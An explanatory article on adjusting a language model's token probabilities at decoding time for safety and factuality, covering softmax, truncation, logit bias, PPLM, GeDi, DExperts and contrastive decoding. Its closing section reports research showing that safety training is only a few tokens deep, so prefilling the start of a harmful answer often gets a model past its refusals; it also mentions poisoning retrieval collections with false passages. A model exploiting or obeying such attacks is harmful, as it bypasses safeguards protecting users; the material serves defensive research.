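# Adjusting a language model's token probabilities for safety and factuality, with one signal or several

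## How a language model picks a token, and what changing its scores does

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called a sampler then picks a token. Developers who want safer or more accurate text can retrain the model, or they can alter the scores just before the sampler picks. For example, they can lower the scores of tokens that tend to begin an insult, or raise the scores of tokens that begin the right answer. The model whose scores they alter is called the base model. Altering the scores doesn't change its weights, which are the numbers set by training.

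### From scores to a chosen token

The raw score is a logit. It can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is", and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "stupid", "friendly" and "tall", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but the calculation is the same.

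The simplest sampler, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which here is "stupid". *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), says that greedy text is generic and often repetitive, and that practitioners do not use the method with large models. The second claim is slightly too strong, since *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes greedy decoding as still widely used and cites Google's report on its Gemini models. The main alternative is random sampling, which picks each token as often as its probability implies, so "stupid" comes up two times in three. With either method, the model adds the chosen token to its input before computing the next set of logits, so an early choice can affect every later one.

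Neither greedy decoding nor pure random sampling works well for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that keeps several high-probability drafts in progress, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure random sampling produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, which contains thousands of poor tokens that are each very unlikely but together probable enough to be picked regularly.

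Two kinds of settings control how often the model picks tokens from the tail of unlikely ones. Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax. At τ = 0.5 the three probabilities in the example become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02; at τ = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest to add up to one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 the example loses "tall", since the other two already reach 0.91, and they rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. Unlike top-k, top-p lets the number of tokens vary with the context, which is useful because hundreds of continuations are reasonable after some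 phrases and only one is after others. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation helps. They proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates.

None of these settings depends on what the tokens mean. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it can't move "friendly" above "stupid" if "stupid" has the higher score. Truncation removes only improbable tokens, so a rude or false one stays if it is probable enough.

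### What adding to a logit does

Subtracting 2 from the logit of "stupid" changes the logits to 0, 1 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. "Friendly" is now the most likely token, although its own logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The ratio between the probabilities of "friendly" and "tall" stays at 2.72 to 1.

In general, adding δ to a token's score zᵢ multiplies the token's odds by exp(δ), where the odds are the token's probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens. By the softmax formula, these odds equal exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other tokens, so adding δ to zᵢ multiplies the numerator by exp(δ) and leaves the denominator unchanged. In the example, the odds of "stupid" start at 1.99. Subtracting 2 from its score multiplies them by e⁻², or about 0.135, which gives new odds of 0.27 and a probability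 of 0.21.

The same δ can thus have very different visible effects. OpenAI offers developers a setting, logit_bias, that adds a fixed number to the logit of any token they name. Its help page gives the example of a recipe site that wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and 10 produced it too often, so the example uses 5. If the token starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent, adding 1 raises it to about 0.3 per cent, adding 5 to about 13 per cent, and adding 10 to about 96 per cent, which would explain these results.

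Subtracting a finite number from a token's score can't reduce its probability to zero. A hard mask can, by setting the probability of the tokens it blocks to zero and rescaling the rest. Top-k and top-p are hard masks that choose which tokens to block by probability alone. In practice, subtracting a large enough number has the same effect as a hard mask. OpenAI's setting accepts values from −100 to 100, and −100 will nearly always block a token.

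Blocking one token doesn't necessarily block a word or an idea, because the model can often express it with other tokens. To keep "time" from following "Once upon a", the help page's example bans two tokens, one with a space in front and one without. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes an experiment in which an older OpenAI model was asked for the capital of France. With 1 subtracted from its logit, " Paris" was still narrowly the most likely token, at about 20 per cent against 18 for the fragment " par". With 10 subtracted, the model still gave the right answer, but wrote it in lower case, as "paris".

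### Signals for safety and for factuality

A more useful adjustment needs a number for every candidate token, the signal sᵢ, that measures how desirable the token is by some standard. A multiplier λ, the strength, sets how much the signal counts. The new logit is zᵢ + λsᵢ, so each probability is multiplied by exp(λsᵢ) and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This operation is called reweighting. In the neighbour example, the signal was −1 for "stupid" and 0 for the other two tokens, and λ was 2. Setting λ to 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

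A safety signal scores tokens by whether they lead towards text that someone has judged harmful. For example, it could help keep an email program's autocomplete from finishing a harmless sentence with a slur. Most early research used toxicity as its standard, which is much narrower than safety. Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that many researchers used, detects comments so rude or unreasonable that they would drive people out of a discussion, so it can miss harmful text that is polite, such as instructions for making a weapon.

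A factuality signal scores tokens by whether they lead towards true statements. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability and then, after "Charles", gives "Darwin" a high probability. Suppose a weaker model gave "Alfred" a higher probability than "Charles", after Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently. A factuality signal would have to adjust the scores for the first name, because after "Alfred" the most likely next tokens complete the wrong answer.

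Factuality is agreement with the world, and it is easily confused with contextual faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied document. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines factuality as grounding output in verifiable knowledge, and includes systems that fetch documents for the model to use. When the document is right, the two standards favour the same tokens. But suppose a user pastes in an essay that credits *On the Origin of Species* to Wallace. If the user asks what the essay says, the faithful answer is "Alfred", but if the user asks who wrote the book, the factual answer is "Charles". The difference matters in practice because attackers can plant false passages in the collections that retrieval systems search, and a signal for faithfulness alone would reward the model for repeating them.

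### The alternatives

Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that it can overwrite the model's existing knowledge, that it needs data and computing power, and that outsiders cannot do it to a model whose weights are private. Prompting, which puts instructions into the text the model reads, takes few resources, but Wang and colleagues point out that slight changes in wording can change the results considerably.

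Other methods edit the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the logits. Their side effects are harder to predict than those of editing the logits directly. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), switching off one type of toxicity-related component in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised perplexity, a measure that rises as a language model assigns a text lower probability, from 8.9 to 10.9 on one dataset and from 13 to 135 on another. Dampening components of a different type, rather than switching them off, left perplexity about the same.

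Filters check a text after it is finished, and can block it or have the model try again. Their one advantage over reweighting is that they can use the whole answer, whereas reweighting has to adjust token probabilities before most of the answer is written.

### First attempts, 2019 to 2021

Researchers took up the idea seriously when they found that models such as GPT-2 readily produced abusive text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) starts from the rule that the probability of a text x given a desired attribute a is proportional to p(x) × p(a|x). A language model supplies p(x) and a small classifier can supply p(a|x), so nobody has to retrain the large model. The paper's method, PPLM, changes the logits indirectly instead of adding the classifier's score to them. At each token, it calculates which direction to shift the model's stored record of the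 preceding text to raise the classifier's score. It repeats this shift 3 to 10 times, then recomputes the logits from the altered record. Without limits, this soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM also penalises distance from the original distribution and blends the new probabilities with the old.

PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent when GPT-2 was prompted with nonsense strings that earlier researchers had optimised to make it produce racist text. The results for ordinary prompts were less clear. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reprints counts based on 50 texts per prompt, in which toxic outputs fell from 6 to 2 for the prompt "Jews" and rose from 4 to 5 for "Blacks". Differences this small could be due to chance.

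Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had GPT-2 complete each one 25 times. Even after harmless openings, the chance of at least one toxic completion was 0.48. They then tried several remedies, including banning a list of swearwords and a simple reweighting in which each token's fixed toxicity score was multiplied by 3 and added to its logit.

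| Method | At least one toxic completion, harmless openings | Same, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Word ban | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Reweighting with fixed token scores | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word ban barely helped, which fits the "paris" example, since a model can be abusive without using any word on the list. PPLM's lead is smaller than it looks because Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 completions per opening from it, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They drew so few because PPLM took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. Further training, which reweighting is meant to avoid, worked far better than fixed token scores.

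Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting a model's internal state works better than reweighting its output probabilities. In their tests of topic control, human judges found about 47 per cent of texts on topic with PPLM, which shifts the internal state, against 36 per cent with reweighting. In the sentiment tests, reweighting did no better than the unmodified model. But the signals used for reweighting were crude, because a list of science words doesn't raise the score of a related word missing from the list, and a fixed score per token ignores the surrounding sentence. Later methods returned to adjusting the output probabilities, with better signals. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes GeDi as using small models trained on particular classes of text to guide a large one by contrast. DExperts compares a model of wanted text with a model of unwanted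 text, and FUDGE predicts, for each possible next token, how the finished passage is likely to turn out.

### Why people want it now

Training is hard to revise once a model is in use, but the rules the model must follow keep changing. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists changing safety policies and differences between jurisdictions among the things no training run can fully anticipate. An operator who reweights token probabilities can change a signal or its strength in an afternoon. The same model can also serve a children's homework site and a hospital pharmacy, with a different signal for each. The survey also cautions that control at this stage cannot make up for a badly trained model, and the early toxicity results support this.

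It also classes decoding methods among those that work on models available only through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a company's model. That is true only if the company gives customers access to the scores, and some companies have been restricting that access. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lists logit_bias and temperature as unsupported. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The companies can still adjust anything in their own systems. Outside researchers mostly need models whose weights they can download, so most of the published evidence comes from open models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are considerably weaker than the strongest systems in use.

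## Writing down the distribution you want

In the neighbour example, subtracting 2 from the logit of "stupid" made "friendly" the most likely word. A developer could also have halved the probability of "stupid", or banned the word. Choosing among such changes requires a statement of what the new probabilities should achieve. Most methods in this field follow from one goal: raise the average signal while staying close to the base model. If pᵢ is the base model's probability for token i, the new probability is

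qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λsᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(λsⱼ)

This is reweighting written in probabilities instead of logits, and dividing by Z does the rescaling.

### Trading signal against closeness

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The goal is then to find the q that maximises

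Σᵢ qᵢsᵢ − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average signal of a token drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a larger λ reduces it. For the neighbour example, where "stupid" has a signal of −1 and λ = 2, three possible choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Probabilities (stupid, friendly, tall) | Average signal | KL divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
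| Leave the base model alone | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Ban "stupid" | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 0 | 1.09 | −0.55 |
| Reweight | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

Reweighting beats every other distribution too, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Call the reweighted distribution q*. Taking logarithms of its formula gives λsᵢ = log(qᵢ*/pᵢ) + log Z. Now average both sides over any candidate distribution q, and subtract KL(q‖p):

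λ Σᵢ qᵢsᵢ − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖q*)

The left side is the goal multiplied by λ. On the right, log Z doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the single best choice.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the result with calculus, which takes longer but gives more intuition. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total. For a KL penalty, this means that sᵢ − (1/λ) log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every token. In the example it is −0.43 for all three. Ordinary samplers solve the same kind of problem, with the model's logits as the signal. Replacing the KL penalty with a reward for spread-out probabilities gives softmax sampling, and using neither gives greedy decoding.

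The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula also describes the ideal result of fine-tuning a model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and exp(λs) as the evidence that updates it. Fine-tuning and reweighting can therefore aim at the same distribution. But fine-tuning scores whole answers, while a sampler works token by token, so the two agree only if each token's signal is a suitable forecast of the finished answer's score.

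The proof shows that reweighting is best for this goal, not that the goal is the right one. KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so moving probability from "1859" to "1895" in a sentence about Darwin changes it by the same amount as moving probability between two synonyms with the same probabilities. The signal therefore has to include everything the operator cares about.

### Hard masks

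If the goal is instead that some tokens never appear, the right answer is to ban them with a hard mask. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, of all the distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, the hard mask gives the one closest to the base model.

Let A be the base model's total probability for the allowed tokens, so that the masked distribution m gives each of them pᵢ/A. For any q that avoids the forbidden tokens, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖m) − log A. Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals m. The remaining divergence is −log A, which in the example is −log 0.33, or 1.09. It would be 4.6 if the forbidden tokens held 99 per cent of the probability. If every token is forbidden, there is no solution, and a working system needs a fallback.

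With a signal of −1 for forbidden tokens and 0 for the rest, reweighting approaches a hard mask as λ grows, because the probability of each forbidden token approaches zero. The probability of "stupid", for example, is 0.21 at λ = 2 and 0.01 at λ = 5.

Einbinder and colleagues use the mask to remove tokens after which a safe answer looks too unlikely. They prefer it to reweighting because a classifier's errors then matter only if they push a token across the threshold, whereas reweighting multiplies every error by λ and exponentiates it. The advantage disappears when many tokens lie close to the threshold, because small errors then change which tokens are removed.

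### Bayes' rule and products of experts

The signal can come from several kinds of model. The invented numbers in this table allow a comparison on the same three tokens.

| | stupid | friendly | tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Classifier: chance that the text will be polite | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expert, a model tuned on polite text | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Anti-expert, a model tuned on rude text | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
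| Base model with an instruction to be polite | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Much smaller model, with no special tuning | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The classifier's row doesn't add up to one, because each entry answers a separate question: if this token comes next, how likely is the finished text to be polite? Bayes' rule, the starting point of PPLM, turns those answers into token probabilities. As Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write it,

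P(token | text so far, polite) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(polite | text so far and token)

Multiplying the base model's row by the classifier's gives 0.067, 0.220 and 0.072. These add up to 0.36, which is the chance that the base model's unadjusted text would be polite. Dividing by that total gives 0.19, 0.61 and 0.20. In the general formula, the signal is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and λ is 1.

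At any other strength, the result no longer follows Bayes' rule. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) raises the classifier's probability to a power greater than one for firmer control. A power of 2 changes the example to 0.03, 0.76 and 0.22. One could read squaring as treating a single classifier as two independent ones that agree, which overstates the evidence. Yang and Klein note that they could scale their classifier the same way, but they choose not to because they want to keep to Bayes' rule.

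A second language model can replace the classifier. In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) proposed multiplying the probabilities from several models and rescaling the result, which lets each model specialise. In Hinton's example, one expert makes the tenses in a sentence agree and another makes the verb agree with its subject, and a sentence keeps a reasonable probability only if both experts give it one. Multiplying the base model's row by the polite expert's gives 0.30, 0.54 and 0.16 after rescaling. The signal is now the logarithm of the expert's probability, again with λ = 1.

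According to a footnote in the journal version, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), an expert's output can be any positive number, not just a probability. Since exp(λsᵢ) is always positive, every reweighting with a finite signal is a product of experts in Hinton's sense.

### Ratios of two models

An expert's probabilities depend on much more than politeness. Krause and colleagues give the example of a model trained on film reviews to write positively, which gives words like "cinematic" a higher probability whatever the subject. A model trained on negative film reviews does the same, so dividing one model's probabilities by the other's cancels this shared effect and leaves the difference in tone.

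Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, build their method on this idea. They multiply the base model's probability by the ratio of expert to anti-expert, raised to a power α:

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ (pᵢ⁺ / pᵢ⁻)^α

In the example, the ratios are 0.125, 5 and 4, and with α = 1 the probabilities become 0.05, 0.73 and 0.22. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose for reducing toxicity, the probability of "stupid" drops to about 0.001. The signal is the contrast log pᵢ⁺ − log pᵢ⁻, and α is the strength λ.

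Code for such methods usually subtracts logits instead of log-probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, show that the result is the same because a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by a constant that depends on the preceding text but not on the candidate token, and rescaling removes it. They wanted to test a model's stock predictions on past data without letting it use knowledge of later events. They tuned one small model on material to be forgotten and another on material to be kept, then used the contrast between them to adjust a large model. This matches a properly retrained large model exactly only if the gap between the large models' logits is a multiple of the gap between the small models' logits. That is generally not the case, so the formula gives an approximation.

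The two models in a ratio can even be the same model with different prompts. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, works this way, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the prompt given a token is proportional to P(token | prompt) / P(token). A developer can therefore compute the classifier's factor by running the base model twice, with and without the prompt. The new log-probability, up to a constant, is

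log P(token) + γ [log P(token | prompt) − log P(token)]

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting, which gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the example. At γ = 2 the probabilities are 0.08, 0.64 and 0.28. Sanchez and colleagues prompted GPT4All, an open chatbot, to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically. With ordinary sampling the answer was not enthusiastic, but with γ = 5 it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" The method nearly doubles the computation because it runs the model twice.

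*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) puts all the ratio methods in one framework. It defines the wanted distribution as the one that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. A positive weight pulls the result towards a model, and a negative weight pushes it away. With a weight of 1 on the base model, α on the expert and −α on the anti-expert, the solution is the formula of Liu and colleagues.

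### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility mask

Contrastive decoding originally had nothing to do with safety. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves and wandering off the subject. Small models have these faults more often than large ones, so they scored each token by

log p(large model) − log p(small model)

The large model is called the expert and the small one the amateur, although neither has had any special tuning. If the large model is the base model, the signal is the negative of the small model's log-probability, and λ is 1.

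In the neighbour example, dividing the base model's probabilities by the small model's gives 0.74, 2.7 and 9.0, which become 0.06, 0.22 and 0.72 when rescaled to sum to 1. "Tall" now has the highest probability, although the base model gave it only 9 per cent, because the small model gave it just 1 per cent.

With a full vocabulary, this becomes a serious problem. Li and colleagues describe a passage about Barack Obama in which the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, while the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio is almost 40,000, so "NetMessage" scored highest, well above sensible candidates such as "1961" and "Hawaii".

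The opposite error can occur when both models are confident in the correct token. For example, "unicorn" is two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is almost zero and worse tokens can score higher.

Their remedy is a plausibility mask, which keeps a token only if the base model finds it reasonably likely compared with its first choice:

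keep token i if pᵢ ≥ β maxⱼ pⱼ

The threshold β lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues use 0.1, which keeps every token whose logit is within 2.3 of the highest. The mask removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves "orn" as the only candidate. In the neighbour example, β = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.067 and keeps all three tokens. Raising β to 0.2 moves the cutoff to 0.13, which removes "tall" and leaves "stupid" at 0.21 and "friendly" at 0.79.

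A classifier used with Bayes' rule needs this protection much less. Its factor can't exceed 1, so no token's probability can be multiplied by more than 1/Z, which is 2.8 in the example. Dividing by another model's probability gives a factor with no upper limit, and the factor is largest where that probability is tiny and least reliable. Li and colleagues' original method is also an extreme case of the general formula for contrastive methods, which Wang and colleagues give as softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the better and worse models. As α grows, the formula's ranking of the tokens approaches their ranking by z⁺ − z⁻ alone, which is Li and colleagues' score and leaves out the first z⁺, the better model's own prediction.

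The mask has to come before the contrast, so that the expert and anti-expert can't bring back a token from the tail. Liu and colleagues therefore apply top-k or top-p to the base model's probabilities first. If top-p were applied afterwards, "NetMessage" would be the leading candidate and would be kept. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the same mask to classifier-free guidance, and notes that this departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation but works well. The result is still the best trade-off between signal and closeness among distributions that use only plausible tokens.

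The mask preserves the base model's confident choices, including harmful ones, which is a bigger problem for safety than for fluency. Suppose the base model assigns "stupid" a probability of 0.95 and "friendly" 0.04. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.095, so only "stupid" survives and no signal can change the outcome.

Li and colleagues tested the full method with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models continued openings from news, Wikipedia and stories, using beam search to find high-scoring text instead of sampling. Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling, though its vocabulary was somewhat less varied. The comparison did not measure safety or factual accuracy, which later researchers adapted the method to improve.

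### What follows from the formula

Adding the same constant to every token's signal doesn't change the token probabilities, because they depend only on differences between logits. A signal therefore doesn't need a meaningful zero. But this also means that reweighting leaves the base probabilities unchanged even if a safety classifier gives every candidate only a 1 per cent chance of leading to a safe answer. An operator who wants the model to stop when every option is bad has to check the scores separately.

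A token with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its signal. Truncation produces such zeros, and so does limited access to a model. When Liu and colleagues adjusted a version of GPT-3, they could see only the 100 most likely tokens through OpenAI's interface, so they had to choose among those. Even so, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 0.52 to 0.11. Yang and Klein consider only the top 200 tokens to save computation.

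Several signals can be combined by adding them, because exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b). Yang and Klein used this to make GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. They trained separate classifiers for metre, for rhyme and for ending a sentence, and added the three log-probabilities to the logits. By an automatic check, 44 per cent of the lines met all three requirements, compared with none from GPT-2 alone and 21 per cent from a fine-tuned version. Plain addition follows Bayes' rule only if the requirements are independent given the text. This is roughly true of metre and rhyme but often false of safety and factuality, so their weights need to be chosen carefully.

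### Methods outside the formula

Some methods average probabilities instead of adding to logits. An equal mix of the base model and the polite expert gives 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25, whereas their product gave 0.30, 0.54 and 0.16. "Stupid" is still slightly ahead, and no expert could bring its probability below 0.33 in an equal mix, because half of the base model's probability always remains. Hinton similarly notes that a mixture can't be sharper than the models in it. But a mixture can give probability to a token that the base model has ruled out. SafeDecoding, a defence against prompts written to get around a model's safety training, combines probabilities additively.

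ARGS, as Einbinder and colleagues describe it, takes the most likely tokens, adds a multiple of each token's safety value to its probability, and picks the token with the highest total. With the classifier's row as the values and a multiple of 1, the totals are 0.77, 1.14 and 0.89, so "friendly" wins. But because the method adds the two numbers, a very low probability barely counts against a token. A token with a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.95 would total about 0.95 and beat "tall", to which the base model gives 90 times the probability. Under Bayes' rule, "tall" would stay far ahead.

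Other methods keep the optimisation but replace the KL penalty or add to it. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these methods, which aim for quality and variety and use no outside signal. A penalty on the sum of the squared probabilities leads to sparsemax, which can set a token's probability to exactly zero without a separate mask. With the original logits of 2, 1 and 0, it gives "stupid" a probability of 1. Another design keeps a KL penalty and adds a reward for tokens that are likely to turn up at least once in several attempts. No simple formula gives its solution, so the paper's software approximates it with a few rounds of small adjustments at every token.

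## Building a safety signal by comparing models

A safety signal built by comparison requires two sets of token probabilities that differ mainly in how safe they are. Researchers have obtained these by training separate models on wanted and unwanted text, training a safer copy of the base model or a small safe model, or running one model with two prompts.

### Training on wanted and unwanted text

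GeDi and DExperts, two of the methods that followed PPLM, both learn from public comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. For GeDi, Krause and colleagues train one small language model on both kinds of comment and tell it which kind each one is. When guiding a large model, they run the small one twice at every token, once with each label, and apply Bayes' rule. Let r be the probability of the text so far plus the candidate token under the non-toxic label, divided by the same probability under the toxic label. If the two labels are equally common,

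P(non-toxic | text so far and token) = r / (1 + r)

In the neighbour example, the polite and rude models gave ratios of 0.125 for "stupid", 5 for "friendly" and 4 for "tall". GeDi's formula turns these into scores of 0.11, 0.83 and 0.80. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these scores and rescaling gives 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. DExperts multiplies by the ratios instead, which gave 0.05, 0.73 and 0.22. GeDi separates the tokens less sharply because its score can't exceed 1.

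GeDi's r also covers the whole text so far, so in long passages the earlier text can outweigh the new token. Suppose the earlier sentences already favour the non-toxic label by 100 to 1. The ratio for "stupid" is then 12.5 and its score is 0.93, against 0.998 for "friendly", so "stupid" would keep a probability of 0.65. To prevent this, Krause and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text. They also remove tokens with low scores. During training, they penalise the small model for misclassifying comments, since a model trained only to predict text tends to be a poor classifier.

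GeDi's main advantage was speed. An ordinary classifier has to be run on every candidate continuation separately, so with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens it takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GeDi's two runs. A guide of 345 million parameters raised GPT-2's time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for PPLM. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters gave the guided text an average toxicity of 1.17, compared with 1.45 for unguided GPT-2, and they rated its language slightly better.

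DExperts uses two separate models, an anti-expert trained on 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic and an expert trained on 1.4 million that none had. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-2 continue 10,000 harmless sentence openings 25 times each. A larger GPT-2 model calculated the perplexity in the table, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Method | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
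|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 openings only) | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone, without GPT-2 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| GPT-2 with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The expert on its own is not much safer than GPT-2, so most of the benefit comes from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Subtracting only the anti-expert still reduces toxicity but makes the text much less fluent, probably because GPT-2 and a model of online comments differ in many ways besides toxicity. PPLM had almost no effect, although it did best in the comparison by Gehman and colleagues. That comparison used a smaller GPT-2 and drew fewer texts from PPLM than from the other methods.

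Human judges saw a smaller difference than the one in the table. They compared pairs of texts, one from each model, and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. They found the two equally fluent. One reason for the smaller difference is that most GPT-2 texts are harmless, whereas the table is based on the worst of 25 texts.

The method also works with little data. Training on about 650 comments took three minutes on one graphics processor and reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level.

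These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, and the danger was that it would produce an insult unprovoked. Chat models follow instructions and have had safety training, so later researchers have tried to make them refuse harmful requests, including those written to get around that training.

### Why the opening tokens matter so much

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in the first few words of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. The model began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

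Those words strongly affect everything after them. Without safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. In ordinary writing, people who open with such an apology seldom go on to do what they were asked, and even a model without safety training reproduces that pattern.

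Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening, and Qi and colleagues found that it mostly does. They measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The usual kinds of training don't correct this. People don't write example answers that start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, it gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening.

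The weakness shows when the model has to continue a harmful answer that has already been started. Given 5 tokens of such an answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42.1 per cent of cases, and given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 per cent. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning, and on ordinary requests so that it would stay useful. The two figures fell to 2.8 and 4.5 per cent.

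Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested deeper training with much longer harmful openings in *Any-Depth Alignment* and found that it moves the weak point further into the answer without removing it. After 500 tokens of harmful text, models trained this way refused only about 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger commercial model, refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 tokens. Newer training may reach further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

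An operator can thus turn a whole answer into a refusal by adjusting just the first few tokens, which takes very little compute. But if harmful text starts after the adjustment stops, the sampler uses the base model's own probabilities, which safety training has hardly changed at those positions.

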